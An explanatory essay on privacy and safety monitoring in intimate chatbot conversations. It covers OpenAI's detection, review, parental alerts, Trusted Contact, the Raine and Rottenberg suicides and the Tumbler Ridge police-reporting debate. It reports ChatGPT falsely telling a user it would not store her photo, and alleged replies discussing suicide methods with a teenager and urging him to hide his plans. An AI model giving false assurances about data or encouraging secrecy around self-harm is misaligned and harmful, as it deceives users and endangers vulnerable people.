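# Safety monitoring and privacy in intimate conversations with AI

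## What is private about talking to a chatbot, and how companies watch for danger

Chatbots are computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. Many people use them for work or study, and many also use them for intimate conversations, about matters they would otherwise tell only a close friend, partner, therapist or diary. Because some of these conversations concern suicide, violence or abuse, the companies that run chatbots monitor users' conversations for signs of danger or abuse, using software, people or both. Monitoring may bring help to someone who needs it, but it also lets the company see things the user may have told nobody else.

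*Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a young woman in China who had a romantic relationship with ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. She wanted to send it a photograph of herself and wrote that she was a bit worried about privacy. ChatGPT's reply began "You don't need to worry, I won't store it". She then sent a picture taken by the sea, in which she wore a new dress.

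That reply came from a language model, a program that produces plausible text, so it was not reliable evidence of what OpenAI does with photographs. According to OpenAI's help page, the company stores chats on its own systems and those of its service providers. If the user clears a chat, OpenAI deletes it within 30 days, unless it has already unlinked the chat from the account or has to keep it for security or legal reasons. A limited number of employees and outside contractors may open a chat to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user who has asked for support, to handle legal matters, or to improve the models if the user has not opted out. Under the current rules, detection software could scan the seaside photograph, and an abuse investigator, a contractor working on training data or a lawyer could view it. The rules may have been different when the woman sent it. She eventually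 found the setting that keeps chats out of training, and told her interviewers that it was tucked away in a corner and that she felt deceived when she found it.

### Companion chatbots and their users

Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Nomi.ai, are designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant over a long period. People also have intimate conversations with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. One person Ma and colleagues interviewed began by asking ChatGPT for workout advice, went on to talk about her unhappy marriage, and later held a wedding ceremony with the chatbot, including rings. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) told chatbots about diagnoses, traumas and money troubles, often while using them for something unrelated. A company therefore cannot separate out the intimate conversations and monitor only the rest.

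Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots, aged 18 to 44, in February and March 2025. Replika was the main companion for ten of them. The users felt safe largely because a chatbot is outside their social circle and so cannot gossip. One said there was "no risk at all" of Replika telling somebody. Chiu and Foote call this horizontal privacy, which is between the user and the conversation partner. Vertical privacy is between the user and the company.

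The interviewees did know about the vertical side of privacy, which concerns what the company can see. Several gave false names or held back photographs, and one said they worried more about the company than about the technology. But they tended to become less cautious while confiding, when they felt immediate relief at being heard and the company seemed abstract. Several were more afraid of the company losing their chats than of it keeping too many.

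Ma and colleagues interviewed 17 adults, mostly in China and the United States, who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI partner. All 17 said they disclosed more as their attachment grew. One complained that people share screenshots of private chats, and said she felt safe with AI. Eleven feared that their conversations might be exposed, especially to friends, family or colleagues. Seven raised concerns about the platform's surveillance and use of data. The sample is small and made up of volunteers, so we can't infer from these counts how common either worry is among users in general. They do suggest that people imagine a leak mainly as someone they know reading their chats, and think less about the company.

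People can answer questions about chatbot privacy differently when the question mentions a company. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell general-purpose assistants. Participants judged the same disclosure differently depending on whether they thought of the assistant as a listener who does not judge or as a company that holds data. The paper also cites a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, in which 60% of respondents said they would prefer an AI reader to a human one for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents said they would prefer the AI reader if the images went to a technology company.

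### Contextual integrity

Several of these researchers use a theory called contextual integrity. Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech proposed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public, where the facts collected may not be secret. She argues that information remains subject to the rules of the setting in which someone shared it, and that letting it leave that setting in a way those rules forbid violates privacy. For example, a friend who repeats the details of your troubled marriage does wrong even though you shared them freely.

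Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any flow of information by five features:

- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the subject, meaning the person whom the information is about;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information moves, such as "in confidence", "with consent" or "required by law".

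The woman in the photograph was also its sender. She believed she was sending it to her partner, on the condition that nobody would store it. If an OpenAI contractor opens it to improve a model, both the recipient and the condition have changed. Under the theory, this is a new flow of information that needs its own justification.

Nissenbaum favours existing privacy rules by default, but accepts that a new flow of information can be justified. She compares the old and new flows by the interests of the people affected, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the setting. In medicine, her example, patients who fear that their records will be shared may lie to their doctors or stay away, so confidentiality serves health. Yet health also justifies passing on facts about a contagious disease, even against a patient's wishes. By the same reasoning, monitoring is hard to defend if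 it stops people from confiding at all, and easier to defend if it protects life without doing so.

The theory is hard to apply to chatbots because they have no settled rules to start from. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) therefore choose a baseline that the company uses a conversation only to produce answers and must justify anything beyond that. They acknowledge that this is a moral choice, not a norm they observed among users. Nissenbaum does not accept notice and consent as sufficient by themselves, so a company could not justify monitoring just by announcing it in its terms of service. Few users read the terms anyway. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 American adults about using general-purpose chatbots for their mental health,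 and 13 said they never read privacy policies.

Users often assume that rules from settings they know also apply to chatbots. They borrow the rules of therapy because they often use the chatbot in place of a therapist. About half of the 21 people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed said professional care was too expensive or otherwise out of reach, and seven wrongly believed that health-privacy law such as HIPAA covered their chats. HIPAA, the American statute on medical records, applies to healthcare providers and certain of their business partners, and most chatbot companies are neither. One woman remembered signing confidentiality papers with her therapists and assumed that the chatbot terms she had accepted included the same promise.

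A chatbot can easily seem like a friend when it remembers last week's quarrel and asks about it. It can also seem like a diary, since the user writes alone and no other person seems to be present. Azam, Karim and Das (2026), in *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion*, collected 2,909 posts about companion apps from 79 Reddit forums over the year to November 2025. They found that users came to treat their chats as intimate records, much like a diary. One user compared a company's stored "memories" to having surveillance at home while talking to friends. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "privacy" and "delete data", so the sample includes few contented users.

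These borrowed rules differ on what should happen when someone may be in danger. A friend who hears something alarming may call your sister. A therapist keeps it confidential unless the law or professional rules make an exception. A diary has no reader who could raise the alarm. Two users who type the same sentence about wanting to die may therefore reasonably expect opposite things from the company.

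### Four decisions: detect, review, act, keep

Monitoring involves four decisions that a company can make separately: what its software looks for, which conversations a person reads, what the company then does, and what it stores. OpenAI's statement *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes how the company handles the first three for ChatGPT.

Detection is automatic. OpenAI uses classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as "possible suicide risk" or "no concern". It also uses reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. When a classifier marks a conversation as possibly needing attention, that mark is called a flag. OpenAI points out that a message may look harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern across several conversations. This is a sound point about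 accuracy, but it is also a reason to have software analyze more of what a person has written. Obscurity offers little protection from software. A Russian man told Ma and colleagues that he sometimes wrote to his companion in Russian and wished the platform good luck in reading it. A modern language model would have little trouble reading Russian, though a human reviewer might.

In human review, company staff or contractors read a flagged conversation. At OpenAI, trained reviewers look at the exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. They may find a breach of the rules or a possible risk of violence, pass the case on for closer review, or dismiss it. OpenAI says it uses people because software can detect a signal but miss intent or nuance. Review thus protects users from false alarms, but only after a stranger has read the conversation. Removing human reviewers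 would avoid that intrusion but leave software to decide whom to ban or report, which is why Cheon and colleagues want a person to examine every case before it goes to the police.

OpenAI's responses to danger range from messages in the chat to police reports. In the mildest response, ChatGPT displays local crisis services, which does not require anyone at the company to read the conversation. Most penalties also involve only the company and the user. OpenAI closes the account, tries to block new ones and hears appeals. If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk using structured criteria. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI reports the user to the police on its own initiative (a referral). The Tumbler Ridge shooting of February 2026 led to a public dispute over this threshold. For teenagers with linked accounts,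 OpenAI may notify parents of acute distress without sharing the conversation.

Retention, meaning what a company keeps, for how long and in what form, gets less attention, and the April statement doesn't cover it. OpenAI says on its help page that it may keep a copy of a "temporary" chat, which never appears in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes. It gives no time limit for chats that it must keep for security or legal reasons.

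Cheon and colleagues follow a conversation along much the same path and note what changes at each step. Detection uses the text for a new purpose, finding risk, but doesn't show it to anyone new. At review, a human reads the text, and referral brings in the state. If prosecutors later use the record, the purpose changes from preventing harm to punishing someone. A company's justification for scanning therefore doesn't by itself justify the later steps.

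### The dangers and the people to protect

What counts as a good decision also depends on the danger, because the person who needs protection is not always the user.

- Self-harm puts the user at risk. The user is also the one whose confidence the company would break by alerting somebody, and who may stop talking if an alert seems likely. OpenAI's April statement relies here on crisis services, encouragement to seek help and notices to parents. It announces a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, and it mentions the police only in connection with harm to others.
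- Threats to others endanger a third person, who usually knows nothing of the conversation and has no say in it. The user's interest in secrecy carries less weight here, provided the threat is real. That is hard to establish. People write violent fiction and vent anger, and OpenAI says its criteria are flexible because a user planning violence may never state the target, means and timing.
- Child sexual abuse material harms the child in the image, whom the company may never identify. American law leaves the company little choice. As Cheon and colleagues explain, a provider that knows of apparent material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, whether or not any danger is imminent. The duty affects storage too. OpenAI keeps images flagged as potential abuse material for manual review even for customers to whom it otherwise promises to retain no data.
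- A user who is a victim of abuse needs protection from somebody else, often somebody close. The words may resemble those of a threat, since both kinds of conversation are about violence. An alert can do direct harm: if the abuser is a parent, a notice to the parents warns the very person the child is hiding from.

Even loving relatives can be the wrong people to alert. A Dutch participant in the study by Ma and colleagues described people who discover through a companion chatbot that they are gay, and asked what would happen if their parents or spouse found out. An alert that discloses only a risk of suicide may still lead the family to ask why the person is at risk.

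### Why end-to-end encryption fits chatbots badly

Messaging apps can use end-to-end encryption to prevent their operators from reading users' conversations. The sender's phone scrambles each message, and only the recipient's device holds the key to unscramble it. The company can still deliver the message because delivery does not require reading it. With a chatbot, the recipient is the company's own model, which runs on computers the company controls and ordinarily needs readable text to compute an answer. Encryption between the phone and OpenAI therefore keeps out eavesdroppers on the network, but OpenAI still has access to the conversation.

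The word "encrypted" can therefore reassure people more than it should. One Nomi.ai user told Ma and colleagues that he trusted the company partly because its people insisted the service was encrypted. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was seriously considering encryption but had no timetable, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats*. OpenAI would probably start with temporary chats, because features such as long-term memory require it to have access to user data. Axios pointed to Apple's Private Cloud Compute as a partial solution. It processes requests on Apple's servers without making the data broadly available to Apple, which requires hardware that its own operator can't get into.

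## Users at risk of suicide: ChatGPT's alerts to parents and trusted contacts

When ChatGPT users talked about suicide, OpenAI at first responded only inside the chat, with encouragement and a crisis line number. Two deaths in the first half of 2025 showed how much a person could tell ChatGPT about a crisis without anyone close to them knowing. OpenAI began alerting the parents of teenagers in September 2025, and in May 2026 it began letting adults name someone to alert.

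### Adam Raine and Sophie Rottenberg

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to confide in it. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and urged him to hide his plans from his family.

They also allege that OpenAI's software gave each message and image a probability score for self-harm and flagged 377 of Adam's messages. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Yet OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, and his parents learned of the chats only by searching his devices after he died. If these figures are right, the software detected warning signs for months,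 but the company had no procedure for telling anyone who could help.

According to the Raines, the software also gave a score of 0% for self-harm to a photograph Adam uploaded on his last morning, which showed the means he was about to use. Anyone who had read his earlier messages would have understood the picture. OpenAI has since tested "safety summaries", which carry warning signs forward so that ChatGPT can recognise a risk that builds up over time. In 2026 OpenAI reported a 39% improvement in safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. They may help ChatGPT respond better, but each is also a new record of what a user said at a very bad time, and some contain errors.

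OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a court filing in which the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back several years. OpenAI also regards the case as misuse because he allegedly got around the safety measures, according to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*. Both sides' numbers could be correct, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help to someone who never seeks it.

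Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had worked as a health policy analyst in Washington, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in February 2025. Months later, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on her laptop. Rottenberg had been using it as a therapist called Harry. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that her human therapist had no idea she was suicidal, and her parents and friend did not know how bad things were. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever called.

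Sophie's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. But without the chatbot, Sophie might have told nobody. An alert to Adam's parents would have reached people who lived with him and were legally responsible for him. Sophie was an adult, so OpenAI would have needed her permission to alert anyone, and the people she might have named as contacts were the ones from whom she was hiding her suicidal thoughts.

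### Self-harm and the police

OpenAI set out its policy in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on 26 August, the day the Raines sued. OpenAI said it might tell the police about imminent threats to others, but was "currently not referring self-harm cases" because of the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

The distinction is better explained by the fact that a suicidal user puts no third person at risk, and that the police may make matters worse. Privacy alone doesn't explain it, since threats to others come up in the same private conversations. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* collected reactions to the policy. Many readers objected that armed officers, who often lack training in calming people down, can make a mental health crisis worse. Al-Sibai pointed to a man whom police had killed earlier that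 year during a delusional episode involving AI. Other readers expected that public, corporate or government pressure would eventually lead OpenAI to report self-harm too.

OpenAI has announced no such extension for adults, and its April 2026 statement maintained the same position. Its position on teenagers is less clear. When it launched parental alerts, the company said it was still working out when to contact the police or emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. Its current help page advises parents to call emergency services themselves and does not mention OpenAI doing so. The August 2025 rule therefore appears to hold, at least for adults, but OpenAI qualified it with the word "currently" and so remains free to change it.

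### Parental alerts

To receive alerts, a parent must link accounts with the teenager, a process explained in OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) and its help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. Either the parent or the teenager can send the invitation, and the other must accept it. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. Alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked, though they may take a few hours to start working.

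Software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it finds. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification. It tells the parent the type of concern and offers some advice, but it does not share any text from the chat, and its support staff cannot provide that text on request. OpenAI does not mention warning the teenager first.

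At launch the alerts covered self-harm. By autumn 2026 OpenAI had added alerts for signs of disordered eating and for the closure of a teenager's account over conversations about violence. An eating disorder can be fatal, but there is usually more time than in a suicidal crisis to persuade the teenager to tell someone, so going straight to a parent is harder to justify.

Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed users in a restricted version of ChatGPT if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This does not link a parent's account, so nobody gets an alert about a teenager whose family has never set up the link.

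### Trusted Contact

Trusted Contact is the version for adults, and it is optional. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, it works as follows:

1. The user names one adult, who receives an invitation explaining the role and must accept it within a week.
2. Software checks the user's conversations for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern.
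3. If it finds any, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
4. Trained reviewers assess the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message. It states that the user discussed suicide in a way that may be worrying, and it asks the contact to check in. It includes no text from the chat.

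The third step protects privacy as well as safety. OpenAI promises that if the user receives no such notice, the conversation will not go to human review for this purpose. Users can tell when a stranger may be about to read what they wrote, which monitoring seldom allows. They can also tell their friend in their own words. But someone who doesn't want help also learns that it may be coming, and can remove the contact in the settings at any time.

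Even a quick review, finished within an hour, can be slow in a crisis. Adam Raine uploaded his last photograph at 4:33 in the morning, and his mother found him a few hours later. A text message sent an hour after the upload, at about 5:30, would probably have arrived while his parents were asleep. An alert sent some weeks earlier, when the number of flagged messages was rising, would have had a better chance of helping. OpenAI warns that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service and that the contact may not be available.

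Trusted Contact is easier to defend than a parental alert by the standard of contextual integrity, because the user chooses in advance who will be alerted and on what condition. A teenager can accept or refuse the link, but only a parent or guardian can receive the alert.

### Whether the alerts work

OpenAI has given little information about results. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) refers to "encouraging engagement from families" with parental controls. A spokesperson told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption", but gave no numbers. There seem to be no public data on how many alerts were false alarms, how many users in danger the software missed, or whether an alert has ever helped. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report, but not until 2027.

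Many users may not know that Trusted Contact exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of it. When she asked ChatGPT's voice assistant about it, the assistant suggested she was thinking of another app. The feature did not work in voice conversations. OpenAI's spokesperson said that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when a user seems suicidal in a typed conversation. By then it may be too late, because the contact still has to accept the invitation. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

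The parental alerts did badly in a test by the Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises families on media and had helped OpenAI develop the parental controls. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but they received no alerts, according to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The assessment warns that the product could give parents false confidence.

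If each of the thirteen accounts had an independent one-in-five chance of triggering an alert, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none. Alerts may work better for real teenagers, because OpenAI's systems also look for patterns over time, and a new account has no history. But a parent who has linked accounts would surely expect an explicit statement about suicide to trigger an alert on its own.

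### How many flags would be false alarms

A system that misses few users in danger will usually flag many who are not in danger. The number depends mainly on the base rate, which is how common the danger is among everyone the software checks. Social networks and schools faced this problem before chatbot companies did.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of its weekly users write something that explicitly points to a possible plan or intention to kill themselves. The company calls this an initial estimate of something difficult to measure. In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users, and 0.15% of 900 million is 1.35 million people a week.

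Suppose a classifier catches 95% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Both error rates are illustrative, not OpenAI's. The classifier would correctly flag about 1.28 million people, but it would also flag about 9 million of the other 898.65 million. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be 12.5%. In general:

precision = (base rate × share caught) ÷ (base rate × share caught + (1 − base rate) × share wrongly flagged)

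The table gives results for three cases, assuming throughout that the classifier catches 95% of the users in danger.

| Users in danger | Others wrongly flagged | Correct flags a week | False alarms a week | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 1% | 1.28 million | 9.0 million | 12.5% |
| 0.15% | 0.1% | 1.28 million | 0.9 million | 59% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | about 86 | 900,000 | about 1 in 10,500 |

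Making the classifier ten times less likely to flag a user wrongly raises precision from 12.5% to 59%. To reach 90%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 6,300 users who are not in danger. For a danger that affects one user in 10 million, even the better classifier is almost always wrong when it flags someone. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote and compares it to a test for a rare disease that flags more healthy people than sick ones.

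A classifier's overall accuracy can hide this. The Raines cite OpenAI documentation in which the company says its moderation software is up to 99.8% accurate on self-harm. A program that never flagged any of ChatGPT's users would be right 99.85% of the time.

Human review can remove many of the false alarms. If reviewers in the first case dismissed 90% of the false alarms and passed on 90% of the correct flags, precision would rise from 12.5% to about 56%. But they would have to read the conversations of 9 million people a week who were in no danger. At ten minutes per flag, handling roughly 61,000 flags an hour would take about 10,000 reviewers working at any moment, day and night. OpenAI describes a small team, so it must send them far fewer conversations, by covering only linked or enrolled accounts, by setting a high threshold that misses more people at risk, or both.

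Voluntary enrolment should also make alerts more precise, because people who know that they are prone to suicidal crises have more reason than others to name a contact. If 5% of enrolled users were in danger in a given week, the classifier with 12.5% precision among all users would reach about 83% among enrolled users. Its error rates would be the same, but a larger share of the people it monitored would be in danger.

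The precision required depends on what happens after a flag. Showing a crisis line to seven people who don't need it to reach one who does causes little harm. Seven unnecessary calls from a frightened parent do more harm, and unnecessary police visits do more still. The 0.15% figure includes people who talk about planning or intent, most of whom will not attempt suicide that week, so OpenAI cannot honestly tell a parent that an attempt is likely. Its wording for trusted contacts, that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way, is suitably modest.

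### Unsafe homes and lost confidences

OpenAI's help page lists no exception to parental alerts for teenagers with an abusive parent. Teenagers cannot unlink the accounts secretly, because OpenAI notifies the parent. The alerts leave out the chat text, but this offers limited protection, since a parent who learns that a child has discussed suicide with ChatGPT can demand the phone and read the history. Teenagers can refuse to link the accounts, but that is hard when a parent pays for the phone and makes the rules.

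OpenAI could reduce this danger. Its reviewers assess the situation before any self-harm alert goes out, so they could check whether the teenager seems afraid of the parent and hold the alert if so. OpenAI could also let teenagers name a different adult. In August 2025 it was exploring a trusted emergency contact for teenagers "with parental oversight", but its help pages still offer them only a parent or guardian. A trusted contact would do little for an abused teenager if the parent could veto the choice.

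An alert can also lead parents to discover that a teenager is gay. OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes raise false alarms, and thinks alerting a parent is better than staying silent. This argument is persuasive when a teenager has a plan and intends to act on it soon, because being outed, however painful, is better than dying. It is much weaker when the signs are vaguer, because many of those alerts may be wrong. Without figures on what share of alerts are correct, parents and teenagers can't judge which kind of alert they are likely to get.

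Alerts may teach users to keep quiet, and this objection applies to more people than any other. Therapists face the same problem, and researchers have studied how promises of confidentiality affect what patients disclose. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden on others. Those who have never told anyone may be reluctant to sign up for Trusted Contact.

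Others do want a trusted contact. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who heads the suicide prevention group Now Matters Now, held focus groups with members of its peer support groups, who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. The members thought it would help to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. They had already talked about suicide with other people, which Sophie Rottenberg had not done even with her therapist.

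OpenAI could reach more people like her by alerting someone without asking the user first, but these users would also have the most reason to stop confiding in ChatGPT. Someone who stops telling it about suicidal thoughts will no longer see its crisis numbers or suggestions to call a friend. For adults, this favours offering Trusted Contact to everyone when they open an account and letting them choose whether to use it.

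## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the threshold for telling the police

A user planning to hurt someone else has little reason to name a trusted contact, so OpenAI has to decide whether to tell the police. In June 2025, the company closed a user's account over talk of gun violence but did not tell the police. Eight months later, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia.

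### From the flag to the apology

Over several days that June, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and reviewers read the conversations. About a dozen employees then discussed what to do, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Some saw signs of real violence to come and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it.

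The two sides in the later lawsuits dispute who made that decision. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the department responsible for public relations overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). They make this allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but can't yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that the head of that department took part, and denied that public relations played any role.

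Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed her. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an education assistant, wounded about two dozen other people and killed herself. After the RCMP published her name, OpenAI discovered the second account and shared it with them.

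Later that month, The Wall Street Journal reported on the June debate. Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February. Two days later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, with a list of changes. Solomon said the company's commitments did not go far enough, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). In an open letter to the town dated 23 April, Sam Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". Turki (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* that David Eby, the province's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

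### The old test and the new one

In June 2025 OpenAI reported a user to the police only if it found a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal. O'Leary's letter words the decision slightly differently, saying the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning". A user who wrote about shooting people but set out no plan could therefore fall below the threshold.

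Under the new criteria, the risk must still be imminent and credible, but reviewers may find such a risk even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. OpenAI has not published the criteria. The table gives one interpretation of how the two tests would treat five invented conversations.

| Conversation | Test in June 2025 | New test |
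|---|---|---|
| Names a classmate, a weapon and tomorrow's date | Report | Report |
| Describes school shootings for days, with no school, weapon or date | Close the account | May report |
| Has bought a gun and writes daily about hating a former boss, with no stated plan | Probably no report | May report |
| Wants revenge on a relative who leaves prison in three years | No report | Probably no report |
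| Drafts a crime novel with a plainly fictional killer | No report | No report |

The change mainly adds reports about people who dwell on violence without setting out a plan. Some of them are dangerous, but many more are venting or writing fiction, and a stated plan was one of the few ways to distinguish the two groups. Planned mass shootings are also far rarer than suicidal crises, so screening for them at the same accuracy produces a higher proportion of false alarms.

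O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account it closed in June 2025 to the police. That is hard to reconcile with the word "imminent", since the attack came eight months later. OpenAI seems to use the word for a danger that is serious and could come at any time. This may be a sensible standard, but users who read that OpenAI reports "imminent" risks will reasonably think it means violence that is about to happen, so OpenAI should explain how it uses the word.

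In her letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI began refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so at least part of that work probably came before the shooting. She did not mention rereading conversations from the accounts that OpenAI had closed for violence under the old criteria. If staff had reread them as the criteria changed, they might have come back to Van Rootselaar's conversations before February. This would have intruded little further on users' privacy, because reviewers had already read the conversations once.

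### What the law allows

The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing their contents. Under an emergency exception in section 2702(b)(8), a provider may disclose them to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that somebody is at risk of death or serious physical injury and that the emergency "requires disclosure without delay". Congress removed a requirement that the danger be "immediate" in 2002, so OpenAI's test was narrower than the statute.

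The Act may not cover chatbots at all, in which case OpenAI never needed the exception. In December 2026 Jacqueline Scott Corley, the federal judge hearing the Tumbler Ridge cases, found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, has a similar rule. Section 7(3)(e) lets a company disclose personal information "without the knowledge or consent of the individual" to someone who needs it because of an emergency "that threatens the life, health or security of an individual". If the person the information is about is alive, the company must inform them "in writing without delay". A separate exception, section 7(3)(d), lets a company go to the authorities on its own initiative if it has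 reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit.

All these provisions use the word "may", so they protect a company that calls the police but don't require it to call. Similarly, OpenAI's policy on government requests for user data states that the company "may disclose user data" where it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). The police can also ask for data in an emergency, but they first have to know there is something to ask about.

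The Canadian requirement to inform the user is a useful safeguard against false alarms, because people can only correct a mistaken report if they know about it. OpenAI's April statement on community safety explains when the company notifies the police but doesn't mention telling the user.

### Canada's proposed law

After the shooting, the federal government asked an expert panel whether chatbot companies should have to tell the authorities about imminent threats of violence, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet. The obvious place for such a requirement was a new version of an online harms bill that had died in Parliament the year before.

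Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, opposed using an online harms law to push companies into reporting private chats. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a brief from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, supported including chatbots in the bill. But it warned that making reporting the priority would raise constitutional and privacy problems and draw attention away from how companies design their chatbots. It preferred risk assessments, published safety plans and a regulator able to enforce them.

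The government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce new duties on social media and chatbot companies, according to *Bill C-34* (2026) by the law firm Torys. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) describes a duty to act "responsibly" and crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. One safety advocate it quotes said the bill's effectiveness would depend on the details.

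A crisis protocol could mean a helpline number, a call to the police or something in between. The bill's critics expect companies to make many reports to the police. Neilson, in *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, argues that companies placed between users and the police will err on the side of caution, harming their users' privacy and free expression. Neilson's organisation, the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, is campaigning against the bill, but his point about incentives is a good one. If a regulator can fine a company for failing to report and nobody penalises needless reports, the company will report too much. Any compulsory scheme therefore needs to penalise groundless reports, or at least publish a count of them.

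### The lawsuits

The mother of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom Van Rootselaar shot and gravely injured, sued OpenAI in the Supreme Court of British Columbia in March 2026. On 29 April seven families filed suits in the federal court in San Francisco, and on 2 September students, teachers and others who had been at the school filed 30 more. British Columbia and the local school board sued in the same court on 21 September. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts theirs as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case there.

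The province wants OpenAI to pay for policing, health care, trauma counselling, and the demolition and replacement of the school. Its main claim is that OpenAI was negligent in not warning the police. To support this claim, it relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California ruling about a psychotherapist whose patient threatened someone. No court has extended that ruling to an AI company.

The province also makes seven other claims, including that OpenAI aided the shooting and designed ChatGPT defectively. In one, negligent undertaking, it argues that OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting and reporting threats and then did it carelessly. This claim does not depend on treating a chatbot company like a therapist. But if it succeeds, it may discourage companies from looking for threats, because a company that never looks makes no promise it could break. A law requiring every large chatbot company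 to monitor for threats would remove this incentive.

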